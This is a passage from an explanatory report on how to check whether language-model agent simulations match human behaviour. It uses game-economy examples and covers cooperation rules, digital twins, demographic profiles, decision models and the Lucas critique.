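The strictest test concerned conditional cooperation, which is how a player's chance of cooperating depends on what the neighbours did last time. Two populations with the same average and spread can still differ in this decision rule. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues estimated it separately for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected.

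In the human data, the chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly as more neighbours cooperated, and the line differed depending on whether the player had just cooperated or defected. The agents also reacted to their neighbours, but often more steeply and not linearly. On the lattice, agents that had just defected reacted in the opposite direction from people. The typical error in the agents' probability of cooperating was 24 percentage points after a defection and 40 after cooperation. Twenty repeated runs gave much the same curves, so chance does not explain the difference.

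The original experiment suggested that some participants may have played without a stable strategy, so the group replaced some agents with ones that chose at random with even odds. In its main example it replaced 20% of the agents, but it also tried other shares on the lattice. All the figures in the table are errors, so lower is better.

| Share of random agents | Total, round by round | Distribution of individual rates | Rule after cooperating | Rule after defecting |
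| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.397 | 0.237 |
| 20% | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.255 | 0.180 |
| 60% | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.060 | 0.137 |
| 90% | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.035 | 0.181 |

A modeller who looked only at the total would choose the population in which three in five agents decide by coin toss. The language-model agents cooperated too rarely, and the coin-tossing agents cooperate half the time, so mixing them raises the average towards the human level. The mix also creates two groups that behave differently, which widens the spread.

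The coin-tossers also improve the rule after cooperation, probably because people who had just cooperated did so again about half the time. But an agent that tosses a coin does not respond to its neighbours, so a studio could not use it to learn whether generous guild members make others more generous. The rule after defection stayed at least 13 points off at every share of coin-tossers. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues present the random agents as an exploration, not as a correction that makes the model human-like.

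### Forecasting a price, and contributing to a group

Economists have estimated decision rules in the same way for simulated markets. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated a laboratory experiment in which six people forecast a price for 50 rounds. In one version, a higher average forecast raised the price, as in a speculative market:

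$$p_t = \frac{20}{21}\left(\bar{p}^{\,e}_t + 3\right) + \text{noise}$$

where $\bar{p}^{\,e}_t$ is the average forecast. In the other version, a higher average forecast lowered the price, as when farmers who expect high prices plant too much. The equilibrium price in both was 60.

The price depends only on the average forecast, so very different groups can produce the same price. Suppose the price was 60 two rounds ago and 70 in the last round. In one group, all six people expect no change and forecast 70. In another, three people expect the rise to continue and forecast 80, while three expect a return to equilibrium and forecast 60, so the average is also 70. Both groups produce a price of about 69.5, but in the next round the price is about 69.1 for the first group and 64.3 for the second. A series of prices can therefore distinguish some groups that produce the same price in a single round.

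The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the broad difference between the two markets when the agents could recall their reasoning from at least three earlier rounds and the randomness setting was high. Prices oscillated and converged quickly to 60 in the market where high forecasts lowered the price, and converged more slowly in the market where high forecasts raised it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues then estimated how much each agent relied on the last price, its own last forecast, the equilibrium price and the recent trend. The agents' forecasting rules varied less than people's, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

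A modeller who has only group data can make the test harder by requiring a simulation to match several patterns. Cross, Haber and Yamins did this in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, using an experiment in which groups of four people contributed to a common fund. In some versions people could gossip about one another, and in one they could also vote to exclude someone for a round. An early design of the simulated agents matched three of six patterns in the human results, including the finding that gossip raises contributions. But in the version with gossip alone, the agents' contributions rose over time, while people's fell. When the researchers also prompted the agents to think about long-term earnings, the agents matched every pattern but one. Both designs would have passed a test that checked only whether gossip raises contributions.

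The researchers revised the agents until they fitted better, so only a new experiment can test the model. They recommend testing its predictions on human participants.

### Plausible networks with the wrong friends

A network of friends or trading partners also has totals, such as the average number of ties and the tendency of similar people to connect. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (October 2026), Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues tested whether a network with realistic totals also gives each person realistic friends. They wrote descriptions of 100 respondents to an American election survey and had five language models choose which of the others each person would befriend. The survey had also asked people how many of their friends and family were Democrats or Republicans, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

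Researchers generated 1,000 friendship networks by varying the model and the prompt. On five structural measures, such as the average number of friends and how far the network splits into clusters, 332 fell within the range of real friendship networks. The share depended heavily on the prompt. It was 2% when the model considered one possible friend at a time and 80% when it chose from lists of fifty.

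But for several models, the one-at-a-time prompt gave people a mix of Democratic and Republican friends closer to the survey's than the lists did. A researcher who selected prompts by network structure would have rejected the one-at-a-time prompt.

Tonin and colleagues then compared pairs of networks from the same model with almost equal political assortativity, a measure of how strongly people connect with others who voted the same way. People's exposure to their own party can differ between two networks with equal assortativity. For example, in one network everyone has four friends, three of them from their own party. In another, everyone also has four friends, but half the people have four from their own party and half have two. Three-quarters of all ties are within a party in both networks. But on the survey's scale, everyone's exposure to their own party is 4 in the first network and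 either 3 or 5 in the second, a difference of one point for each person. Among the structurally plausible networks, Tonin and colleagues found average differences of around one point for several kinds of tie in one model, Qwen2.5 7B, and smaller differences in other models.

The errors against the survey varied by model and by group. Three models separated Democrats and Republicans too sharply, and the other two mainly gave people too few Republican friends. All five underestimated the number of Democrats that Hispanic respondents and people aged 45 to 59 knew. Larger models were not more accurate. People may misjudge their friends' politics, and the survey question also covered family. These problems could explain part of the gap between the simulations and the survey, but not the differences between two simulated networks with the same assortativity.

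A studio that simulates trade between players could make the same mistake. The simulated network might have the right number of trades and the right number of trading partners per player, but show new players buying from one another when in reality they depend on a few veterans.

### When a matching total is enough

A correct total can still be useful. If the same 100 players go on playing under the same rules, both potion simulations correctly forecast 10 sales a day, which is all a studio needs if it only wants to know how many coins potions will remove next week. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that agreement on the total can be informative for a limited forecast under conditions close to those already observed. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues add that a model can predict well while most of its parameters are badly wrong, because its output depends on only a few combinations of them.

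But a combination of parameters that doesn't affect one output may strongly affect another. If the game can supply only 12 potions a day, potions run out about one day in five in the first simulation and never in the second, so the spread matters to a studio that wants to avoid shortages.

The make-up of the population can also change. Suppose auction sales of a billion coins a week come either from 10,000 sellers with 100,000 each or from 100 sellers with 10 million each. The studio's plan for the auction tax fails if sales drop by more than 20%, which would take 2,001 sellers leaving in the first case and 21 in the second. A studio that has checked only total sales cannot tell which risk it faces, but it could find out in minutes by ranking the sellers in its log.

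Explaining or influencing behaviour also requires accurate decision rules, which are harder to check. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (November 2026) measures how single language-model agents decide whether to share a post, then uses those measurements to predict how far posts spread through whole networks of such agents. The predictions were accurate when the measurements included both the number of an agent's contacts who had shared the post and its total number of contacts. Three sharing contacts out of four influence an agent differently from three out of three hundred. The equivalent for a studio is to record what players saw as well as what they did. If the studio logs purchases but not the listings on players' screens, it cannot distinguish a player who rejected a high price from one who never saw the offer.

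## What demographic profiles add to the prediction of behaviour

When simulated players match the aggregate data but not individual behaviour, an obvious remedy is to describe the players better. In most simulations with language-model agents, the modeller gives each agent a profile with an age, an income, a job and perhaps some habits, and expects it to act as a person of that description would. This works only if the profiles resemble the real population and each trait changes the agent's choices in the way it changes people's. Modellers know a good deal about making profiles representative, but the evidence that traits change agents' choices in the right way is much weaker, especially for age, sex and income.

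### Making a population of profiles

Suppose that, of 100 players, 50 are under 30 and 40 spend heavily. If a modeller draws each agent's age and spending separately, the simulation will match both totals but not the number of players with each combination of age and spending. The table shows the real counts, with the counts expected from separate draws in brackets.

| | Light spenders | Heavy spenders | Total |
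| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 40 (30) | 10 (20) | 50 |
| 30 and over | 20 (30) | 30 (20) | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Drawing simulated players' age and spending separately produces twice as many young heavy spenders as the game has. A studio planning an expensive item for young players would then expect twice as many buyers as it should, and checking the average age or the share of heavy spenders would not reveal the mistake.

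Modellers usually take the combinations of traits from a survey and the totals for each trait from a more reliable source, then reconcile them by iterative proportional fitting. Suppose the table comes from a small survey, and the studio knows that 70% of its players are actually under 30 and that 40% are heavy spenders, as before. The modeller multiplies the under-30 row by 1.4 and the older row by 0.6 to correct the ages. This raises the number of light spenders from 60 to 68, so the modeller rescales the columns, which shifts the age totals slightly, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. The result is 51 young light spenders, 19 young heavy spenders, 9 older light spenders and 21 older heavy spenders. Drawing age and spending separately would have given 28 young heavy spenders.

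The rescaling does not change the odds ratio, which measures how strongly age and spending are associated. It is $(40 \times 30)/(10 \times 20) = 6$ in the survey and remains 6 at the end. The method therefore preserves the pattern in the survey data, even if that pattern is wrong. If the survey happened to include no young heavy spenders, that cell stays at zero however many times the modeller repeats the steps.

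Thirty-six traits with five levels each have about $10^{25}$ combinations, too many to measure how common each one is, so modellers preserve only some of the relationships between traits. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, draws on collections of profiles that together hold about a billion records. When a profile lacks a trait, the program generates a value based on the person's other demographic traits, and it can reweight the sample by iterative proportional fitting. *EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took its agents' ages from the American census and their hourly earnings from a curve fitted to tax filings. Unless something else links the two, an 18-year-old is as likely as a 50-year-old to be among the top earners.

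In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Hong Kong constructed a population of this kind from survey data, with 500 million household records of 36 fields each. They drew each household's finances jointly, given its age, income and total spending, and then adjusted household size and some figures for debt, home ownership and assets to match known totals. This avoids the error in the table for the traits they tied together. However, the 500 million records contain no more information about real households than the surveys they came from. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) still counts the reliable generation of profiles for a chosen population as an unsolved problem, since the survey data that would help most are slow and expensive to collect.

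### Who the players are

Census totals are the wrong target for simulating a game's population, because players are not a cross-section of the country. In a classic 2008 study, Dmitri Williams, Nick Yee and Scott Caplan surveyed about 7,000 players of EverQuest II and, with the operator's cooperation, linked their answers to the server's records of their play. The average player was about 31, and roughly four in five were men. A modeller who copied the census sex ratio would have simulated more than twice as many women as the game had.

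Those figures are nearly twenty years old and come from one game, and the players who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. A studio could collect its own figures by sending a short questionnaire to a random sample of accounts and offering an in-game item for completing it. It could then tabulate its players' spending by age and check from the logs whether the people who answered play and spend like those who did not.

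### How consistent people are

Even accurate demographic profiles are unlikely to predict each person's behaviour perfectly, because people are inconsistent. Researchers measure this inconsistency by asking the same people the same questions twice.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, did so with 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions over four rounds. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences, well-known experiments on bias, and whether people would buy 40 products at given prices. The researchers gave a language model most of a person's answers and asked it to predict the rest. Such an agent, meant to answer as one particular person would, is called a digital twin. About two weeks after the third round, the same people answered the held-out questions again. The score is

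$$\text{Accuracy} = 1 - \frac{d}{R}$$

where $d$ is the average gap between the predictions and the person's answers, and $R$ is the width of the scale. Predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores $1 - 1/6$, or 0.83.

The twins had an accuracy of 71.7%. People predicted their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.7%, so the researchers calculated that the twins reached 87.7% of the human ceiling. But random guessing already scored 59.2%, and the twins covered 12.5 of the 22.5 points between guessing and the ceiling, a little over half.

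Retest consistency is also not a strict upper limit on prediction accuracy. Someone who picks the cheaper of two swords 90% of the time, and otherwise the more expensive one, will make the same choice on two occasions with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$. A program that always predicts the cheaper sword will be right 90% of the time. Retesting is useful for measuring how noisy people are, but a predictor that reaches 100% of the retest score has not necessarily captured everything predictable about them.

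### Taking the profile away

Early work with language models tested how well they matched groups. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents and compared its answers with the survey's. According to *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), the model recovered the spread of opinions in many subgroups, but the study did not test whether it matched particular people. A simulation could reproduce the spread of opinions among Republicans by giving each Republican some other Republican's answer.

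Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tested predictions for individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their lives, and a language model then answered surveys as that person, with the whole transcript in its prompt. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes, these agents matched the person's answer 69% of the time. The people matched their own answers 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later, so the agents scored 0.85 relative to that rate. On the same scale, agents given only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and agents given a paragraph the person had written scored 0.70.

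The interviews therefore improved the agents' predictions by about 14 points on questions of opinion, but did not measurably help in economic games. The participants played five of these games for real payments, including ones where they chose how much to give away or put into a common fund. The agents' typical error was statistically indistinguishable whether they had the interview, the paragraph or four demographic traits. This result is more relevant to a game economy, and a two-hour interview provides far more information than any studio will have about its players.

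Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the most thorough removal test. They invited Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring, luxury goods and news, and compared 164 outcomes with the digital twins' predictions. They then reduced the information given to the language model in stages.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
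| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Nearly all of the accuracy came from the language model's general idea of how people answer. Fourteen demographic traits added about one point, and 500 further answers added 0.2 of a point, which is within the range of chance. The full record did help to rank people, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between individuals.

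Two models can predict individual purchases equally accurately even when only one identifies which players buy more. If one player buys 2 potions a week and another buys 4, a model given only their ages may predict 3 for both, while a model given their full records may predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one potion, but only the second model ranks the players correctly. That makes it more useful to a studio deciding whom to offer a discount. The first model is better for forecasting total sales, because its predictions add up to the actual total of 6, while the second model's add up to 8.

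Park's results look much better than Peng's, partly because the tests differed. Park's demographic agents had four traits, while Peng's had fourteen, including income, education, religion and party, so a longer record had less to add in Peng's tests. Park's interviewer asked about subjects that overlap with the General Social Survey, such as race and policing. Peng's studies used new material, and many were unrelated to the questions the person had already answered. A twin seems to do best on questions close to the ones its record covers. The choice of language model does not explain the gap, at least up to 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.232.

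### Past behaviour as a predictor

A game studio would naturally use records of what players did last month. Behaviour often reveals demographic information. Dahiya cites a study of more than 58,000 volunteers in which the pages people had liked on Facebook distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. If a player's purchases reveal as much, the player's age will add little to a profile that already includes them. In the Lightspeed simulation, even a profile summarising past play improved the accuracy of predicting the next action by only 1.85 points, because the model's input already included the recent actions.

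Li and colleagues provide the clearest test on household finance. They trained a small model, YN-mini, on about 2.9 million survey answers on saving, borrowing, risk and financial knowledge, then tested it on people it had not seen. On 20,000 of those answers, they also ran it without the person's profile and with a stranger's profile. They compared it with a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each question.

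| Input | Accuracy | Score with rare answers weighted equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's own profile | 74.4% | 37.8% |
| No profile | 71.2% | 31.5% |
| Another person's profile | 69.6% | 34.2% |
| Most common answer to the question | 71.7% | 32.1% |

The profile helped, and the drop with a stranger's profile shows that the model used its contents. But accuracy was less than three points above the baseline. The gain was larger on the second score, which averages over the possible answers instead of over people, so correctly predicting an unusual answer counts for more. The second score is more useful to a studio that cares about rare big spenders.

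The baseline, a table with one entry per question, also scored higher than 13 of the 14 models on the full test of 240,458 answers. It scored 71.8%, compared with 63.8% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 62.1% for GPT-6 Luna. Only YN-mini, which had trained on answers to the same kinds of question, did better. The general models scored lower than the baseline even though they had each person's full profile.

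Li and colleagues then tested directly how well past behaviour predicts spending. They simulated the spending of 1,060 urban households in China from September to December 2018, around the income-tax cut that October, using trained language models and a calculation of what a perfectly rational household would do. Each household's forecast for the year combined the four simulated months with eight months at its earlier rate of spending. As a baseline, they assumed that each household would spend what it had spent before.

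Of the twelve rules tested, only one beat that assumption. Its typical error was 51,312 yuan a year against 52,421, an improvement of about 2%. It predicted individuals slightly better than any other rule, but it put average spending at 79,746 yuan, about 20% below the real average of 99,301. Skill at predicting survey answers did not carry over to spending. YN-mini, the best predictor of survey answers, had an error of 72,430 yuan, much worse than the assumption's 52,421.

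For a studio, this makes last month's log the strongest starting point for predicting what players will do. Its language-model agents have to be more accurate than a forecast that every player will repeat last month's behaviour, and this evidence suggests that is difficult even with a detailed profile.

### How groups turn into stereotypes

Demographic traits have a limit that no improvement in language models can remove. The variation between people splits into variation between groups and variation within them:

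$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid g]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid g)\big]$$

where $Y$ might be weekly spending and $g$ the player's age group. Let half the players be under 30 and spend 40 coins a week on average, while the rest spend 60, and let people within each group typically differ from its average by 50 coins. The variation between groups is $10^2 = 100$ and the variation within them is $50^2 = 2{,}500$, so age accounts for less than 4% of the total. An agent that knows only its age and spends its group's average is as accurate about the group as it can be. But the simulated players differ from the overall average by 10 coins and the real ones by 51.

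A language model can also exaggerate the difference between groups. If the young agents spend 20 coins and the older ones 80, the overall average is still 50, but the spread rises to 30 coins. A test that compares only the total spread would count this stereotype as an improvement, so the test has to compare the spread within each group. Dahiya describes research by Angelina Wang and colleagues that found both errors. Language models given a demographic identity tended to reproduce what outsiders think of the group instead of what its members say, and they made the members too much alike.

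Detailed records reduce these errors but do not remove them. In Peng's studies, the twins varied less than the real people on 154 of 164 outcomes. Adding 500 answers about a person still left the twin closer to a twin with only demographic traits than to the person. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers differed on average by 0.13 from those of the demographic-only twin and by 0.25 from the person's.

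Toubia's twins varied less than people in their economic choices. Every twin chose the gamble with the lower risk and lower reward, while people were split. A simulated game with such players would have no market for loot boxes, which sell random items at poor odds. In a guessing task, all the twins used the best strategy, compared with about 30% of people. The lack of variety can also inflate the measured effect of a change, because researchers measure effects relative to the spread of answers. Park's agents showed a larger effect than people did in all five of the experiments they repeated, and in one the effect was 2.97 for agents and 0.33 for people.

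Accuracy also differs by group. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In Park's study, the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted political groups was 12.4 points when the language model was given demographic traits and 7.9 points when it was given interviews. Park's explanation, in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, is that interviews contain people's idiosyncrasies, so the model relies less often on generalisations about race.

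The Hong Kong simulation shows how a stereotype can determine the choices of a whole age group. Li and colleagues had 12 million of their constructed households choose between postponing a 20,000 yuan purchase and borrowing for half or all of it, then repeated the choice with 30,000 yuan and a higher credit limit. The second offer raised average spending by about 9,160 yuan among households whose decision-maker was between 25 and 34. All 2,364,307 households with a decision-maker of 65 or over postponed the purchase both times. Older people may well borrow less, but some of them buy cars and new kitchens on credit. Li and colleagues say this boundary needs checking against real demand before anyone uses the age pattern for forecasting.

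YN-mini's method of choosing answers may have contributed, because it calculates a probability for each option and returns the most likely one. If it gave every older household a 10% chance of borrowing, about 236,000 of them should borrow, but it would predict that none do.

### Decision models

Decision models, a new kind of AI model, take a description of a situation and a list of options and return a probability for each option, without writing any text. A simulation can then easily draw each agent's choice according to those probabilities. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) is the first published test of these models as stand-ins for people in economics. It compares ten decision models with eight language models.

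One test used profiles of 1,000 respondents to a household survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, with traits such as age, sex, education, state and income. The models answered two of the survey's questions, on what the household would do with 10% more or 10% less income. Each question had seven possible answers, from saving everything to various mixtures of spending, saving and repaying debt. The models' answers were compared with the respondents' using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The four decision models that lead general benchmarks had divergences of roughly 0.24 to 0.43, while spreading answers equally over the seven options gave 0.66. Most language models did worse than the equal spread, at 1.22 to 2.47, because they kept choosing the same one or two answers.

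The other two settings were classic economic games and a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between two jobs at different wages. As the pay for a flexible job fell, the share of real applicants who wanted it declined gradually. The decision models reproduced this decline quite well, while the language models mostly switched from one job to the other at a single wage. The difference would matter for the auction tax, because if simulated sellers all tolerated a tax of 1.4% and all left at 1.5%, the studio could badly misjudge how many real sellers it would lose.

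In the games, the four leading decision models were closer to the human distribution than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons, but their advantage was smaller than that result suggests. People's choices were sometimes close to evenly spread, and the decision models beat an even spread by at most 2.4% of the range of answers. One of them, Jev, did worse than an even spread. The language models were better at matching the most common human answer. Between 25% and 30% of the real applicants seem to have chosen a job at random, without paying attention, which nearly all the models almost never did. Saxena and colleagues removed these careless choices before comparing the curves, so the good match applies only to attentive applicants.

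These results provide little evidence about what demographic profiles add. Saxena and colleagues used profiles only in the survey, and none of their three checks on that result removed them. In the games and job choices, the variety in responses came only from the models' probabilities. A model can reproduce the spread of a population's responses without information about individuals, so matching that spread is different from predicting what each person will do. For example, Jev came much closer than most language models to the spread of answers in the American survey, but in the Hong Kong test it predicted 65.3% of individual answers correctly, 6.5 percentage points less than always giving the most common answer.

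This matters once a simulation runs for more than one step. If the program draws every player's choice each day from the same probabilities, the game has no regular customers, which was the weakness of the first potion simulation in the previous section. The simulation can produce regulars only if each player's description includes what they bought before.

The strongest argument for decision models is their low price. Saxena and colleagues estimate that simulating 10,000 agents for 50 periods would cost $3 to $9 with the cheapest of the four decision models, compared with $400 to $600 with GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon. A studio could therefore afford the many runs needed to test profiles properly.

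### Tests that would settle it

Nobody has published a test of this kind on an online game's logs, but a studio could run one. It could survey 10,000 players for age, sex and income, join the answers to their logs from January to April, and use the profiles to predict what each player buys and sells in May.

The studio would first run the agents with the full profile, then remove one field at a time and measure how much worse the predictions get. Following Li's stranger test, it could instead replace a field with another player's value. This keeps the prompt's length and layout the same, so a change in the result cannot come from the wording, to which language models are sensitive. Removing single fields can also mislead when two of them carry the same information. If hours played and character level are each enough to identify a committed player, the predictions get much worse only when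 both are removed. The studio should therefore also remove fields in groups, especially all the demographic fields together and all the behavioural fields together.

The studio should score each group of players separately. If a model is right about 95% of the purchases of ordinary players and 20% of those of the top 1% of spenders, its overall accuracy is 94%, but it is mostly wrong about the people who may bring in half the money. Within each group, the studio should compare the spread of behaviour as well as the average, since the formula above shows how easily a simulation can get the average right and the spread wrong.

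The last comparison is with a simple statistical model. One is the forecast that each player will do in May what they did in April. Another is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability $p$ that a player makes a purchase:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{purchases last month} + \beta_2 \times \text{hours played} + \beta_3 \times \text{age}$$

Fitting this model takes seconds and answers part of the question without any simulated players. If $\beta_3$ is close to zero, age adds almost nothing to the prediction of purchases once the log is known, at least in this simple form. The studio can then change only the ages in its agents' profiles and compare their purchases. If the simulated players' purchases change with age but the real players' do not, the agents are reproducing a stereotype, and the studio should remove age from the profiles.

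## Whether the simulation still holds after a rule changes

A model that predicts May's purchases well from April's may still fail in June if the studio raises its auction tax from 1% to 2% on June 1, because players may choose differently under the higher tax. A studio that doesn't change its rules can often forecast with a simple statistical model, so the main reason to build a simulation is to learn what a new rule would do.

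### Lucas's argument

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments could not rely on the statistical models they used to choose policies. Economists estimated relationships from past data, such as that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and used them to predict how a new inflation rate would affect unemployment. But such relationships come from people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect. When the policy changes, so do their decisions, and the old relationship may disappear.

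Suppose the crafters in a game make 1,000 swords a week, plus 20 more for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what they expected, because they mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for swords:

$$Q = 1000 + 20\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

For a year, inflation $\pi$ moves between 0 and 6%, and crafters always expect 2%. The logs fit the line $Q = 960 + 20\pi$ perfectly, where $Q$ is the number of swords crafted and $\pi$ is in percent. A studio that wants 1,160 swords calculates that it needs 10% inflation and adds coins until inflation reaches that rate. In the first week, crafters make 1,160 swords. Once they expect 10% inflation, output falls back to 1,000, but inflation stays at 10%.

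Held-out data from the same year would not have revealed the problem, because the line fits those weeks too. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) describes the problem in general terms. An economy's outcome is $G(x, r(x))$, where $x$ is its state and $r$ is the policy rule. A statistical model fitted under one rule learns only that combination, so under a new rule $r'$ it is wrong by the difference between $G(x, r'(x))$ and $G(x, r(x))$. More data from the old rule cannot reduce this error. Lee (2026) notes in *Position* that machine-learning researchers study much the same problem under the name "distribution shift".

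According to Uneasy Money's blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), Lucas's remedy was to build models only on "deep" parameters, meaning people's tastes, the available technology and the limits on resources. As its title suggests, the post argues that the models of Lucas's own school fail his test.

A modeller who has chosen the right deep parameters still has to estimate them. Suppose each seller will accept an auction tax up to some personal limit, and 95% of trade goes through the auction at a 1% tax. At 2%, the share might be 90% or 60%, depending on how many sellers have limits between 1% and 2%. Auction sales would fall by about 5% in the first case and 37% in the second, and the studio's plan fails if they fall by more than 20%. Six months of logs at a constant 1% tax are equally consistent with both cases.

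Past responses predict the effects of some rule changes better than others. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites Eric Leeper and Tao Zha's argument that people take a long time to notice a modest policy change, so the old relationships may hold for small changes over short periods. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) stresses the difference between changes people see as passing disturbances and those they see as new rules. A surprise weekend of double loot is a passing disturbance, so logs of earlier double-loot weekends may predict its effects well. A permanent tax rise announced in the patch notes is a new rule that players know about from the first day, so earlier logs may be a poorer guide.

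An old relationship can also break for reasons other than expectations. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) lists outside shocks, such as a jump in food or energy prices. If its forecast failed, the studio would have to find out whether players had reacted to the tax or left for a rival game released that week.

### The reply, and what it assumes

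Lucas's argument applies to agent-based models with fixed rules, as *ADAGE* (2025) acknowledges. If simulated crafters are programmed to make $960 + 20\pi$ swords, they will follow that rule at any inflation rate. The usual reply is to let agents adapt. ADAGE has two layers, one in which agents adjust their behaviour to the environment and another that adjusts the environment in response to them, as a government might.

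Language models make this reply easier to put into practice, since the studio only has to write the 2% tax into the prompt. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that agents based on language models are less exposed to the Lucas critique because they can reason about a new situation instead of following a preset rule.

But the modeller is now assuming that the way agents adapt will stay the same. A common learning rule has people correct a fraction $\lambda$ of their error each week:

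$$\pi^e_{t+1} = \pi^e_t + \lambda\,(\pi_t - \pi^e_t)$$

In the sword example, crafters' expectations start 8 points too low when inflation rises to 10%. After four weeks, the gap is 0.5 points if $\lambda = 0.5$, which leads crafters to make 10 extra swords a week, and 5.2 points if $\lambda = 0.1$, which leads them to make 105. During the year in the logs, crafters ignored the ups and downs in inflation and kept expecting 2%, so a modeller would estimate $\lambda$ as zero. That estimate would be wrong as soon as inflation stayed at 10% long enough for crafters to notice.

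Simulations with language-model agents rely on the model reacting to a described rule as the players would. Kuroki and colleagues reran one simulated economy with several language models and got different patterns of output, unemployment, inflation and inequality, so at most one of the models can have adapted as people do. People may also take longer to adapt than a simulation allows. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a planner sets taxes for 100 agents with written profiles, who adjust their labour within each tax year and whose skills never change, whereas real taxpayers may take years to retrain or change jobs. The planner found tax schedules close to those recommended by the economist Emmanuel Saez's theory, but this does not show that real taxpayers would respond as the agents did.

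Accurate predictions under the old rules do not show that a simulation will hold after a rule changes. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-3.5 to predict how loans would have turned out at other interest rates, and treats accurate prediction of actual loans as necessary but not sufficient for trusting those predictions. Lenders charge risky borrowers more, so a model could learn that high-interest loans often go unpaid and wrongly predict that a lower rate would make a risky borrower safe. Similarly, *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) describes how a panel of simulated people can pass rough checks on overall answers and still give imprecise estimates of how people respond to a change.

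### Testing against changes that really happened

An intervention test checks whether a simulation reacts to a rule change or a shock the way real people did. Games suit this well because studios change the rules often and have logs from before and after each change.

The simplest test uses a rule change with a known date. Jagex could build a simulation from logs that end just before December 2021, when it introduced its 1% auction tax, and then stop adjusting the simulation. It would run the simulation forward with and without the tax, using the same starting state and random numbers. The difference between the runs is the predicted effect, which Jagex would compare with what players did. The test needs real figures from before and after the change, which the Lightspeed simulation of a new trading platform lacked. It also needs a language model whose training text ends before the change,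 because a later model may have been trained on accounts of what happened.

Other things usually change at the same time as the rule. A staggered release helps with this. Suppose the tax starts on server A on 1 March and on server B on 1 April, and that in March auction sales fall by 12% on A and by 5% on B. If both servers would otherwise have moved together, the effect of the tax is

$$-12 - (-5) = -7 \text{ percentage points}$$

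A simulation that predicts a 12% fall from the tax alone is therefore wrong, even though it matches the raw figure for server A. Lucas's point about expectations also applies, because players on B know that the tax is coming and may sell early to avoid it. If early selling raised B's sales by 3 points in March, B's sales would otherwise have fallen by 8%, and the tax itself lowered A's sales by only 4 points.

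In a randomised trial, the studio chooses at random who gets the new rule. Randomising players within one server would give a misleading result for a tax, because untaxed sellers could undercut taxed ones. If taxed players' sales fell by 30% and untaxed players' sales rose by almost as much, comparing the two groups would make the tax look very harmful although total sales had hardly changed. The studio should randomise whole servers instead. With 20 servers, each group would have ten, enough to detect a large effect but perhaps not a small one.

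Games also produce such experiments by accident, because companies run many copies of the same world for different players. Castronova (2005), in *On the Research Value of Large Games*, studied where players set up markets in EverQuest and where they chose to fight in Dark Age of Camelot. Both are coordination problems, in which the best choice is whatever everyone else chooses. Castronova concluded that coordination shapes the behaviour of whole societies of players.

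The auction tax creates the same kind of problem. Players who leave the auction need somewhere to meet, and almost any town square will do if enough others pick it. A server might settle on a place within days or never. Because a good match with a single server could be luck, the studio should run its simulation many times and compare the range of results with the range across servers.

### A potion at twice the price

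Castronova also ran a deliberate experiment, because many people doubted that players who pretend to be elves and dwarves would respond to prices in the normal way. For *A Test of the Law of Demand in a Virtual World*, Castronova, Bell and colleagues (2008) built a small online game called Arden, set in Shakespeare's *Richard III*. They then made a copy that differed only in the price of a basic health potion, which cost 30 gold pieces instead of 15.

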